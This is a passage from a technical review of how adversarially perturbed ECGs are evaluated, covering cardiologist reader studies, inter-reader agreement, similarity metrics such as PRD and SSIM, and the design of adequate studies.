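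A simple model makes these scores easier to interpret. Suppose a reader really sees the alteration in a share d of the pairs and guesses on the rest, getting half of those right. The share of right answers, p, is then

$$p = d + \frac{1-d}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad d = 2p-1$$

A score of 62% means the reader saw the alteration in 24% of SAP pairs, and a score of 95% means they saw it in 90% of PGD pairs. Smoothing therefore made the alterations much harder to see. The interval for SAP runs from 4% to 42% of pairs, so its perturbations were hard to see but not invisible.

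Chen and colleagues instead showed their crowd workers an original ECG with two altered versions, each made with a different distance, and asked which version was closer to the original. Each of the three comparisons between distances had 600 sets, and five workers judged each set, for 9,000 judgements in all. The table gives the result of one comparison. In the other two, the combined distance beat L2 in 84% of sets, and smoothness beat the combined distance in 59.67%.

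These percentages count majority votes. In the comparison between smoothness and L2, smoothness won 22.67% of sets by only three votes to two. The published vote counts imply that between 64% and 78% of individual judgements favoured smoothness, which is still a clear preference but less lopsided than the majority-vote percentages.

The workers had to choose between two altered traces even if both looked obviously wrong, so their preferences cannot show that either alteration was imperceptible. Because they had no medical training, they also had no reason to give more weight to a lost P wave than to a bump on an empty stretch of baseline.

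### Diagnosing the altered trace

Han and colleagues' two readers answered "different class" in only seven of 500 judgements. However, the preprint mentions no control pairs with different diagnoses, such as one normal and one AF recording. Such pairs would have shown whether the readers were really checking, because without them a reader who always answered "same" would score 100%.

Chen and colleagues showed three cardiologists one trace at a time and had them name its class, which is a better test. Of the 12 original recordings, six were normal, three showed AF and three showed other rhythms. Each appeared once unaltered and three times altered, once for each distance. All three cardiologists gave every altered trace the same class as its original.

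Seeing no changes in 36 traces does not establish that changes never happen. If the perturbation changes the reading of a share q of ECGs, the chance of seeing no change in n independent traces is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest q that the result leaves reasonably open:

$$q = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For n = 36, q is 8%. But the 36 traces came from only 12 recordings, and readers will probably get every version of a recording right if its rhythm is unmistakable. Counting recordings instead of traces gives n = 12 and q = 22%. For the three AF recordings alone, q is 63%. Having three cardiologists does not triple the sample, because they all read the same traces.

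Each cardiologist also saw every recording four times in a set of 48. Shuffling hides which version is which, but the heartbeats are the same, so a reader who recognises a recording may repeat an earlier answer. Chen and colleagues report that even the cardiologist who misread one AF recording gave its altered versions the same class as the original. That cardiologist may have held a firm opinion about the rhythm or remembered the trace.

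The cardiologists assigned the L2 traces to their original class just as reliably as the smooth ones, despite the suspicious peaks, so their answers also do not favour either distance. Only the crowd workers' judgements support smoothness over L2.

### Peak-to-peak intervals and instrument noise

Chen and colleagues suggest that the diagnoses never changed because most of the perturbation fell in the valleys of the trace, while the cardiologists judged the rhythm by the intervals between peaks. The cardiologists thought instrument noise might have caused the small changes.

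The cardiologists therefore noticed at least some of the perturbations, so these were not strictly imperceptible. Their remark is better evidence that the traces looked natural, since they found an innocent explanation for the marks. But their task was to classify the rhythm, not to judge whether a trace was genuine. Readers who suspected tampering might have explained the same marks differently.

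Small perturbations leave the peak-to-peak intervals unchanged, so the cardiologists' method is good evidence that the normal recordings did not turn into AF. It provides little evidence that the rest of the trace kept its meaning, because a reader who looks mainly at the peaks could miss the loss of a P wave, and none of the four classes in this test depended on the ST segment.

SCAR alters that part of the beat, and its evidence from readers is the weakest. Jia and Liao write that cardiologists "confirmed" the plausibility of its changes, and that the traces therefore pass a "Visual Turing Test". They don't say how many cardiologists took part, or how many traces the cardiologists saw, what they were asked or how they scored. A Turing test also needs genuine traces for comparison, and the preprint mentions none.

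Jia and Liao also say that lowering SCAR's frequency limit from 15 to 5 Hz makes the altered traces visually indistinguishable from the originals, but they again report no reader test. If the amplitude limits stayed the same, the slower perturbation could still be 1 or 2 mm high on ECG paper.

### Real or fake?

Neither Han and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues showed readers a trace on its own and asked whether it was genuine. The closest evidence comes from synthetic ECGs, which a computer generates from scratch or reconstructs from other signals.

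In *Reconstructing 12-lead ECG from 3-lead ECG using variational autoencoder*, three cardiologists labelled each ECG in a mixed set of 50 as real or generated, and got 52%, 44% and 44% right. Most of the cardiologists in *PPGFlowECG* also scored close to 50%. Cardiologists can evidently find generated ECGs hard to recognise. But the samples were small, and a score of 52% on 50 ECGs is compatible with a true rate of 65%, which is what the electrophysiologist scored on SAP pairs.

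These results don't apply directly to attacks, because a generator learns to imitate whole ECGs, while an attack adds a signal chosen for its effect on a network. The perturbation may be much smaller than a generator's errors but may also look less like anything in a real recording.

In the *DiffuSETS* test, some cardiologists labeled many more ECGs as generated than others did, whether the ECGs were real or not. The share of generated ECGs that a reader catches therefore means little without the share of real ECGs that the same reader mislabels.

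Zhou, Zuley and colleagues demonstrated this with mammograms in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021). Their network inserted or removed cancerous tissue, so the changes were more like SCAR's than SAP's. Five breast radiologists first looked at 100 images they knew were real. They then judged another 100 real images without knowing what the set contained, and after that a set of 436 images, half of them fake.

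| Radiologist (years of experience) | Real images accepted, all-real set | Real images accepted, mixed set | Fakes caught, mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 89% | 94% | 29% |
| 2 (13) | 60% | 65% | 51% |
| 3 (12) | 92% | 100% | 35% |
| 4 (7) | 60% | 94% | 71% |
| 5 (under 1) | 53% | 61% | 44% |

Radiologist 5 caught more fakes than radiologist 3 but accepted only 61% of the real images, little better than guessing. Radiologist 3 missed most of the fakes but never rejected a real image. If the set had contained only fakes, radiologist 5 would have looked like the better detector.

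Three of the five radiologists accepted 60% or fewer of the images in the all-real set, which shows how much the question itself can influence readers. If readers rejected 40% of the ECGs in the same test with only altered ECGs, the perturbation might not have caused any of the rejections.

Jia and Liao suggest using SCAR's traces to train clinicians to recognise forgeries. Zhou and colleagues tried similar training by showing the radiologists 100 real images, each beside its fake version and the difference between the two. In a new set of real and fake images, radiologists 2 and 3 caught more fakes than before (65% and 51%), but radiologist 5 caught fewer (27%). Radiologist 2 also accepted fewer of the real images (49% instead of 65%). Training clinicians on forged ECGs could likewise make them distrust genuine ones.

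### A natural-looking trace can still shift the diagnosis

In a second task in *PPGFlowECG*, the cardiologists looked for AF in 100 segments, half of which had it. They saw the optical pulse signal alone, with a real ECG, or with a synthetic ECG generated from the pulse signal. Mean accuracy was 0.81 with the pulse signal alone, 0.89 with the real ECG added and 0.87 with the synthetic ECG added.

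The accuracies were similar, but the kinds of error differed. With synthetic ECGs, the cardiologists recognised more of the AF segments (92%, versus 88% with real ECGs) but correctly ruled out AF in fewer of the other segments (88% versus 93%). These differences amount to only two or three segments per reader, so they may be due to chance. If they are real, the synthetic traces made the cardiologists slightly more likely to diagnose AF, which a real-or-fake test would not have revealed.

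Some developers of synthetic ECGs therefore ask the two questions separately. The evaluation in *Diffusion-based Conditional ECG Generation with Structured State Space Models* covers whether the given labels fit each trace, and then whether the trace is synthetic. For *MedalCare-XL* (2022), a database of simulated 12-lead ECGs, cardiologists took one test on telling real ECGs from simulated ones and another on identifying the disease shown.

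### How often clinicians disagree about unaltered ECGs

If a reader's diagnosis changes after an ECG is perturbed, that is evidence against the perturbation only if the diagnosis would have stayed the same without the perturbation. In *Reliability of single-lead electrocardiogram interpretation to detect atrial fibrillation*, Hibbitt, Brimicombe and colleagues (2024) compared how two highly experienced cardiologists read 1,843 single-lead ECGs, which people aged 65 or over had recorded at home with a handheld device. The cardiologists classified each recording as AF, not AF or "cannot exclude AF", and agreed on 86.1%.

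Part of that agreement comes from the many recordings without AF. Cohen's kappa, κ, corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement pₒ with the agreement pₑ that would arise if each cardiologist handed out the same number of each diagnosis at random:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.861-0.716}{1-0.716}=0.51$$

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When Hibbitt and colleagues gave more weight to disagreements between AF and not AF, κ was 0.58, which they call moderate. At least one cardiologist diagnosed AF in 270 recordings, but both did so in 144 of them. On low-quality recordings, the two cardiologists agreed 63% of the time and the weighted κ fell to 0.17.

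These ECGs were harder than most because software and a nurse had already removed people with no sign of AF. Hibbitt and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which cardiologists agreed on 99.7% of 12-lead ECGs, but 93% of those were normal. They also cite another screening study, in which pairs drawn from 15 cardiologists agreed on 69% of single-lead ECGs. In *Inter-observer agreement in athletes ECG interpretation using the recent international recommendations*, three observers agreed on 85 to 91% of athletes' ECGs, with κ between 0.54 and 0.72.

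Hibbitt and colleagues' two cardiologists disagreed on 14% of the diagnoses. If one had read the originals and the other had read altered copies, a perturbation with no effect would have seemed to change that 14%. Studies therefore need to compare each reader's diagnosis of an altered trace with the same reader's diagnosis of the original.

The same reader may give a different answer when shown the same ECG again. Hibbitt and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. If it happens for 5% of unaltered ECGs, a perturbation that appeared to change 5% of diagnoses would have had no effect. Chen and colleagues' three cardiologists made 108 judgements of altered traces without changing a class. At a rate of 5%, and with independent judgements, the chance of that is 0.4%. Probably either their recordings were easier than those in the screening study or the cardiologists recognised the repeats.

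A reader study that uses only easy recordings can underestimate how often a perturbation changes a cardiologist's diagnosis, because it may leave out the cases where a change is most likely. If a cardiologist is unsure whether the baseline shows P waves or noise, a small change there could lead them to decide either way. Attacks on the classifier are also likely to succeed on these recordings.

### What an adequate study would need

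*ECG-RSI* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a partial example of how to test such ECGs on readers, although its ECGs were not adversarial. The researchers edited the heart rate or an interval to create training questions for an AI model, and two physicians independently reviewed 240 of the edited ECGs. The physicians first scored the shape of the waves (0.86 on average) and the consistency of the leads (0.83) without knowing the intended edit. They then compared the ECG before and after, and scored how well the other features had been preserved (0.79, interval 0.73 to 0.84). κ between the two physicians was 0.78.

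This order makes sense because readers cannot forget an edit once they have seen it. But Wang and colleagues report no scores for unaltered ECGs, which can also look odd, so a score of 0.86 might be close to what a genuine ECG would get.

In studies of adversarial ECGs, readers should first diagnose single traces without being told about tampering. Researchers should then reveal that some traces are altered and ask which ones look genuine. Side-by-side pairs should come last because they reveal the most.

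The set should contain both the original and altered traces. It should also include originals with a random smooth signal added, equal in size to the attack's perturbation, to show whether the attack affects readers more than ordinary noise does. A few traces with a plainly different diagnosis would show whether readers are paying attention. Successful attacks should be well represented, since a claim about fooling the classifier depends on them.

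Researchers could avoid showing anyone the same recording repeatedly by adapting a design from *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*. Ten radiologists read the same 720 mammogram exams, but each exam was blurred to a different degree for each radiologist. An ECG study could vary the amplitude of the perturbation in the same way to find the level at which diagnoses begin to change. Each reader would also need to see some unaltered ECGs twice, preferably weeks apart, to measure how often diagnoses change without any perturbation.

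Finally, the researchers should state in advance how large an effect they would still regard as negligible. Suppose readers change their diagnosis on 5% of unaltered repeats, and the chosen margin is 3 percentage points. The study must then show that altered ECGs change the diagnosis less than 3 points more often than repeats do. If the perturbation truly has no effect, the number of ECGs needed in each group for an 80% chance of showing this is about

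$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 2\times 0.05\times 0.95}{0.03^2}\approx 830$$

Here 1.96 corresponds to a 95% interval and 0.84 to the 80% chance of success. A margin of 5 points would require about 300 ECGs per group. If readers are guessing, showing that they pick out the altered trace in fewer than 55% of pairs would take about 785 pairs. With 100 pairs, as in Han and colleagues' test, even a score of exactly 50 would have a 95% interval of 40 to 60%.

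These numbers assume independent readings. More readers do not make up for too few recordings, but they show whether a result holds beyond one or two people. The margin should also apply to each important diagnosis separately, because hundreds of unchanged normal ECGs could hide a problem with ST elevation. Studies with many more readers are practical. In *An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI for Routine Radiology*, 204 radiologists from 11 countries read images through a web platform.

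## Where similarity metrics and clinical judgement disagree

Reader studies take cardiologists' time, so many researchers support a claim of plausibility with a similarity score instead. Software can score thousands of altered ECGs in minutes, with repeatable results. But the usual scores add up the differences between two traces without regard to where in the heartbeat they occur, and a cardiologist's diagnosis can depend on their location.

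### How the scores work

Let x₁ to xₙ be the original voltages and y₁ to yₙ the altered ones. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of (xⱼ − yⱼ)². The percentage root-mean-square difference (PRD) compares the size of the change with the size of the original signal:

$$\mathrm{PRD}=100\times\sqrt{\frac{\sum_j (x_j-y_j)^2}{\sum_j x_j^2}}$$

The correlation coefficient is the cosine similarity after subtracting each signal's average, so neither a constant offset nor a signal's overall size affects it. Both scores have a maximum of 1.

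The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from image research. *GreedyPixel* (2025), a paper on attacking image classifiers, gives a formula that equals the product of two fractions:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\times\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}$$

Here μ is a signal's average, σ² its variance and σₓᵧ the covariance of the two signals. The constants C₁ and C₂ keep the formula stable when the other terms are close to zero. Identical signals score 1. Software usually calculates SSIM in a small sliding window and averages the results.

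### One heartbeat, five changes

In a simplified ECG, the heartbeat repeats every 0.83 seconds, or 72 times a minute. The P wave is half a sine wave, 0.05 mV high and 100 milliseconds long. The QRS complex is a triangle 1 mV high and 80 milliseconds long, and the T wave is half a sine wave 0.3 mV high and 160 milliseconds long. The rest of the beat is flat at 0 mV.

A half-sine of height A and duration D contributes A²D/2 to the sum of squares, and a triangle contributes A²D/3. The P wave therefore contributes 0.000125, the QRS complex 0.0267 and the T wave 0.0072, for a total of 0.0340 (in mV² times seconds). Deleting the P wave from every beat gives

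$$\mathrm{PRD}=100\times\sqrt{0.000125/0.0340}\approx 6\%$$

Adding 0.1 mV to every sample contributes 0.1² × 0.83 = 0.0083 to the error, so

$$\mathrm{PRD}=100\times\sqrt{0.0083/0.0340}\approx 49\%$$

The table adds three more changes. Its SSIM values use the whole beat as a single window and the standard constants for signals with a range of 1 mV.

| Change to every beat | MSE (mV²) | PRD | Cosine | Correlation | SSIM | Effect on the reading |
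|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P wave deleted | 0.00015 | 6% | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.997 | May change the rhythm diagnosis |
| P wave 80 ms earlier, PR interval 0.24 s instead of 0.16 s | 0.00029 | 8% | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 | First-degree atrioventricular block |
| ST segment raised by 0.1 mV for 80 ms | 0.00096 | 15% | 0.988 | 0.987 | 0.98 | Reaches the threshold for ST elevation in a limb lead |
| 0.1 mV added to every sample | 0.010 | 49% | 0.94 | 1 | 0.77 | None |
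| Whole trace delayed by 20 ms | 0.019 | 69% | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.71 | None |

Deleting the P waves might lead a cardiologist to conclude that the beats start near the junction between the atria and ventricles instead of in the sinus node. Yet the harmless constant offset produces a percentage root-mean-square difference (PRD) eight times that of the deletion. Correlation is unaffected by the offset but is lowest for a short delay that leaves every wave and interval intact.

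A zigzag of ±0.01 mV, like those PGD produces, has a PRD of 5% on this beat. A PRD of 5 or 6% could therefore come from either a ripple that a reader might miss or the loss of every P wave.

Sliding windows improve SSIM somewhat. In a 100-millisecond window that contains only the P wave, deleting the wave lowers the score to about 0.07. But the other windows are unchanged, so the average over the beat is still about 0.89. The constant offset scores much lower than the deletion, because it lowers the score of each window of flat baseline to about 0.01.

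SSIM also depends on the constants C₁ and C₂, which image researchers usually set to (0.01L)² and (0.03L)², where L is the range of possible values (255 for an ordinary image). If software kept L at 255 for an ECG measured in millivolts, the constants would be far larger than the other terms in the formula, and the offset's score in the table would rise from 0.77 to 0.998. An SSIM value for an ECG is hard to interpret unless the researchers report L and the window.

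### SSIM in two ECG papers

*ECG-ATK-GAN* reports SSIM scores of 99.00 to 99.95% for unaltered ECGs and six kinds of attack on two databases. These scores measure how closely the output of the paper's generator, a network trained to produce ECGs, resembles real test signals, attacked or not. They do not compare attacked ECGs with their originals, so a high score does not show whether the attack was visible.

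The HopSkipJump results have an SSIM of 99.42% on MIT-BIH and 99.51% on the other database, but the paper attributes the defence's poor performance against this attack to signals with "too much high noise and no clear pattern". The researchers chose most of the perturbation sizes by eye, looking for values that seemed realistic and hard to discern.

The same table reports MSE and a normalised root-mean-square error. For signals between 0 and 1, the normalised error should be larger than the MSE, but in nine of 14 cases it is hundreds of times smaller, so the two values are probably swapped in those cases. If they are swapped back, the generator's MSE on MIT-BIH is about nine times as large for HopSkipJump as for unattacked signals, while SSIM falls by only half a percentage point.

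Jia and Liao used the similarity index SSIM to help choose the 0.2 mV limit. At that limit, the SSIM between altered and original ECGs stayed above 0.93, although SCAR visibly imitates ST elevation. In the example above, raising the ST segment to the diagnostic threshold gives an SSIM of 0.98. An SSIM of 0.93 is therefore not evidence that SCAR preserves the diagnosis. Jia and Liao also do not report the SSIM window or constants they used.

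### What compression researchers learned

Engineers who compress ECGs faced this problem long before anyone attacked an ECG classifier. Lossy compression discards part of the signal, so its developers have to show that the compressed ECG still supports the same diagnosis.

Němcová, Smíšek and colleagues reviewed more than 40 measures in *A Comparative Analysis of Methods for Evaluation of ECG Signal Quality* (2018). PRD was the most popular, but they explain that a PRD of 5% can be worse than one of 10% if the first comes from a distorted ST segment and the second mostly from removing noise. PRD also depends on how a database stores its signals. MIT-BIH files add 1,024 units (about 5 mV) to every sample. If researchers forget to subtract this offset, the PRD for deleting the P wave falls from 6% to 0.24%.

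To set thresholds, two experts judged two leads from each of 125 ECGs at 33 levels of compression. At the strictest limit, set so that they saw no diagnostic distortion in any signal, the average PRD was 5.4% after correction for the signal's mean. Earlier studies had described signals with a corrected PRD below 9% as good or very good. Deleting the P wave in the example gives a corrected PRD of 6.7%, which passes the 9% limit but fails the 5.4% limit. If the QRS complex were 1.5 mV high instead of 1 mV, the same deletion would give 4.7% and pass both.

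The experts also noticed specific failures that an average error would not reveal. In some heavily compressed signals, a bump appeared where a P wave might be, although the original had none. Compression could also remove the spike that marks a pacemaker's pulse.

PRD can also be high when processing preserves the diagnosis. In *Diagnostic Quality Assessment for Low-Dimensional ECG Representations*, Kovács, Böck and colleagues (2022) removed a simulated baseline drift perfectly and got a PRD of 20.4%. Their processing of one real recording with baseline wander produced a PRD of 67.5%, but three cardiologists rated the result as clearer, and their answers indicated no important diagnostic loss.

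Researchers who add noise to ECGs and keep the original labels assume that the diagnosis is still readable. Venton, Harris and colleagues (2021) did this in *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*, adding recorded noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 to 10 decibels, or a PRD of 32 to 56%. Keeping the labels seems reasonable for AF, because R peaks usually remain visible. It is riskier for ST depression, another of their three classes, because baseline drift of that size can tilt the ST segment.

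### The weighted diagnostic distortion

Zigel and colleagues (2000), in *The weighted diagnostic distortion (WDD) measure for ECG signal compression*, compared features of the heartbeat instead of samples. Software measures features such as the duration of the P wave, the QT interval (from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave), the shape of the T wave and the ST elevation in both signals. The WDD is a weighted average of the squared differences:

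$$\mathrm{WDD}=100\times\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i(\Delta\beta_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

Here Δβᵢ is the normalised difference in feature i, and λᵢ is its weight. Three cardiologists rated ECGs compressed by four algorithms, with and without seeing the original. WDD correlated more strongly with their ratings than PRD did.

The WDD can still be low when an important feature changes. According to Němcová and colleagues, it uses 18 features. If all have equal weight and only one changes, by a normalised difference of 0.5, the WDD is 100 × 0.25/18, or about 1.4. That one change could be a longer PR interval, which would be enough for a new diagnosis. Giving important features larger weights would help, but the right weights depend on the disease, and Němcová and colleagues note that a non-cardiologist set the weights in the original study.

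Němcová and colleagues calculated the WDD only from beats in which their software located all eight landmarks in both signals, so a perturbation that erased a P wave could remove that beat from the calculation instead of raising the score. They call the WDD the most comprehensive measure but do not recommend it in practice, because it is slow and depends on imperfect wave-finding software. *Generalized Rational Variable Projection With Application in ECG Compression* (2020) omits the WDD for similar reasons and adds that no standard code exists for it.

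Later measures avoid the need to find individual waves by splitting the ECG into frequency bands with a wavelet transform and calculating a PRD for each band. *Wavelet energy based diagnostic distortion measure for ECG* (2007) weights each band by its energy, and *Multiscale entropy-based weighted distortion measure for ECG coding* (2008) weights it by its entropy, a measure of irregularity. The energy-based measure sorted compressed ECGs into five quality groups with 95% accuracy in work that Němcová and colleagues cite. But baseline drift shares frequencies with the ECG, and this measure gave a distortion of 59.7% for the recording that cardiologists found clearer.

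These measures have passed tests on compression distortions, but an attack may not resemble those distortions. Němcová and colleagues warn that their thresholds are only "a rough guess" for other algorithms or databases. Many of the measures they tested rose and fell together as compression increased, but an attacker could look for a perturbation that scores well on all of them and still changes the diagnosis.

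### Measuring waves and intervals directly

Researchers can report each measurement separately. *SE-Diff* compares generated and real ECGs by their PR and QT intervals, the durations of the P, QRS and T waves, and the height of the ST segment 60 milliseconds after the QRS complex. A cardiologist can interpret an 80-millisecond error in the PR interval more easily than an SSIM of 0.996. A constant offset or a short delay also doesn't change these measurements if the software works properly.

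Checks on a fixed list of ECG measurements miss any change that the list does not cover. A normal PR interval and QRS duration do not rule out extra ripples between beats that resemble the fibrillatory waves of atrial fibrillation. If researchers take the median of a measurement over 12 beats, one abnormal beat may not change the result. *Graph-Based ECG Synthesis with Activation-Consistency Certification and Diagnostics-Aware Morphology Curation* (2026) adds checks for flat traces, missing or inverted QRS complexes, and waves in an implausible order. These checks catch gross failures, but a perturbation of a few hundredths of a millivolt will rarely trigger them. The system's simulator also supplies the times at which the heart muscle activates and recovers, which researchers attacking recorded ECGs do not have.

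One compromise is to measure the PRD of each wave separately, as *Adaptive Sampling of the Electrocardiogram Based on Generalized Perceptual Features* does alongside the WDD. In the example, deleting the P wave gives a PRD of 100% within that wave, but the harmless 0.1 mV offset gives 283%, so the baseline must be corrected before the PRD is measured.

An attack optimised against these measurements can also exploit errors in the measuring software. If it must keep the measured PR interval constant, it can either preserve the interval or cause the software to mismeasure it. For instance, the software might label a small bump before the QRS complex as a P wave when a cardiologist would see noise. Measuring the results with software not used in the attack would make this less likely. Physicians can also check the measurements. When Wang and colleagues edited one interval at a time, their two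 physicians gave a score of 0.82 for how well the ECGs reached the intended value, so a physician may not see exactly the change that an edit specifies.

### Signal quality and equipment tolerances

A signal-quality index estimates whether an ECG is clean enough for a particular purpose, such as measuring the heart rate. Some indices need only one trace, so an insurer or hospital could use them without having the original for comparison. They can detect jagged noise from PGD or a loose electrode. But if someone neatly erases the P waves, the ECG may still get an excellent score, and an attack optimised against the index would tend to produce smooth changes.

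A clean-looking trace can lack diagnostic information even without an attacker. In the experiment by Kovács and colleagues, cardiologists rated most of the processed ECGs as better than the originals, but their main diagnoses for the two versions agreed only 73%, 88% and 92% of the time, depending on the cardiologist. An expert who examined the disagreements found that some information had disappeared from the ST segment.

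Equipment standards already contain tolerances for ECG measurements. IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2003), an international standard for ECG machines, sets acceptable average differences and standard deviations for automatic interval measurements. The tests use artificial ECGs and 100 patients' ECGs from a European project. *The History and Challenges of SCP-ECG* (Rubel, Fayn and colleagues, 2021) explains that a panel of cardiologists provided reference measurements in that project. The standard also requires manufacturers to disclose how noise changes the results. A 2011 edition of a related IEC standard incorporated these requirements.

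These tolerances were designed to find faulty measuring software and are less suited to testing perturbations. If an attack lengthens the PR interval by 80 milliseconds in one of 100 ECGs and leaves the rest alone, the average difference is 0.8 milliseconds and the standard deviation is 8, although one patient now appears to have a conduction problem. An attack that lengthened some intervals and shortened others could have an average difference of zero. The test on artificial ECGs also allows testers to remove outliers. MEDTEQ's *IEC 60601-2-25 Update Guide (2005 to 2011 edition)* notes that under one reading, testers could discard four of the 17 measurements, and in a study of adversarial ECGs those four might be the successful attacks.

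The standard for exchanging ECG files once allowed compression that slightly distorted parts of the signal. According to Rubel and colleagues, the 2020 version no longer allows filtering, discarding samples or subtracting an average beat to compress the signal. Because the file must now match the recording exactly, the standard needs no measure of acceptable distortion.

### Explicit diagnostic criteria

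Diagnostic criteria test whether a perturbation preserves the label more directly than any similarity score does. Software could check whether the perturbation has introduced ST elevation, lengthened the PR interval beyond 0.20 seconds or removed the P waves. A perturbation that fails such a check needs a cardiologist's review even if its SSIM is 0.999.

Passing the checks is weaker evidence, because many diagnoses, including infarction, depend on more than thresholds. An attack can also satisfy a 0.1 mV threshold by raising the ST segment by 0.099 mV in every limb lead. The software would report no ST elevation, but a cardiologist might still find the trace worrying. Researchers could add a safety margin, but they would then reject some perturbations that leave the diagnosis unchanged.

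### Can a formula replace a reader?

There is a reasonable case for similarity metrics. Cardiologists disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier readings. When the three cardiologists in Kovács and colleagues' study classified the shape of P waves in repeated recordings, two agreed with their earlier answers with a κ of 0.82, but the third had a κ of only 0.49. A metric gives the same pair of ECGs the same score every time, and it can be applied to every altered ECG in a test set instead of a few dozen.

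For very small changes, a formula alone may be enough. Němcová and colleagues argue that if the largest error at any sample is low enough, for instance about the size of one recording step, nobody can misdiagnose the ECG because of it. Their maximum-error measure, one of the eight they recommended, is the same as the amplitude bound ε. The argument is convincing except for ECGs that already lie almost exactly on a diagnostic threshold, and it becomes weaker as ε grows.

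Kovács and colleagues take the opposite view, that judging whether processing has changed the diagnostic information "will always require human expertise". "Always" may be too strong. Their test replaces most diagnoses with simple questions that engineers without medical training can answer, such as whether a P wave is positive, negative or absent, and software might eventually answer them as reliably as people do.

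A similarity metric that works well on ordinary ECGs can still fail on adversarial ones, as arrhythmia classifiers do. Bao and colleagues note that a generated ECG can have a low error even though its ST elevation has faded. A generator produces such exceptions by accident, but an attack searches for changes that raise the classifier's loss while keeping the similarity score within the permitted limit, so it may find them far more often than chance would. Replacing the metric's formula with a trained network would not solve this.

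A small perturbation can change the classifier's answer even when the altered ECG closely resembles the original. *ECGGuard* (2026), which presents a method for hiding watermarks in ECGs, argues that a high signal-to-noise ratio cannot establish that its own harmless-looking changes are diagnostically safe. It says developers must test the effect on each class of arrhythmia, especially the rare ones.

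A computed measure is therefore more useful for rejecting perturbations than for approving them. A new ST elevation or a missing P wave is a good reason to doubt that the label still applies, but a high SSIM is only weak evidence that it does. A measure provides better evidence if researchers did not also use it to constrain the attack, because optimizing under that constraint can produce changes that exploit the measure's gaps. Researchers could use such measures to select the most doubtful ECGs for cardiologists to read, and add a random sample of those that passed to estimate how many harmful changes the measures missed.
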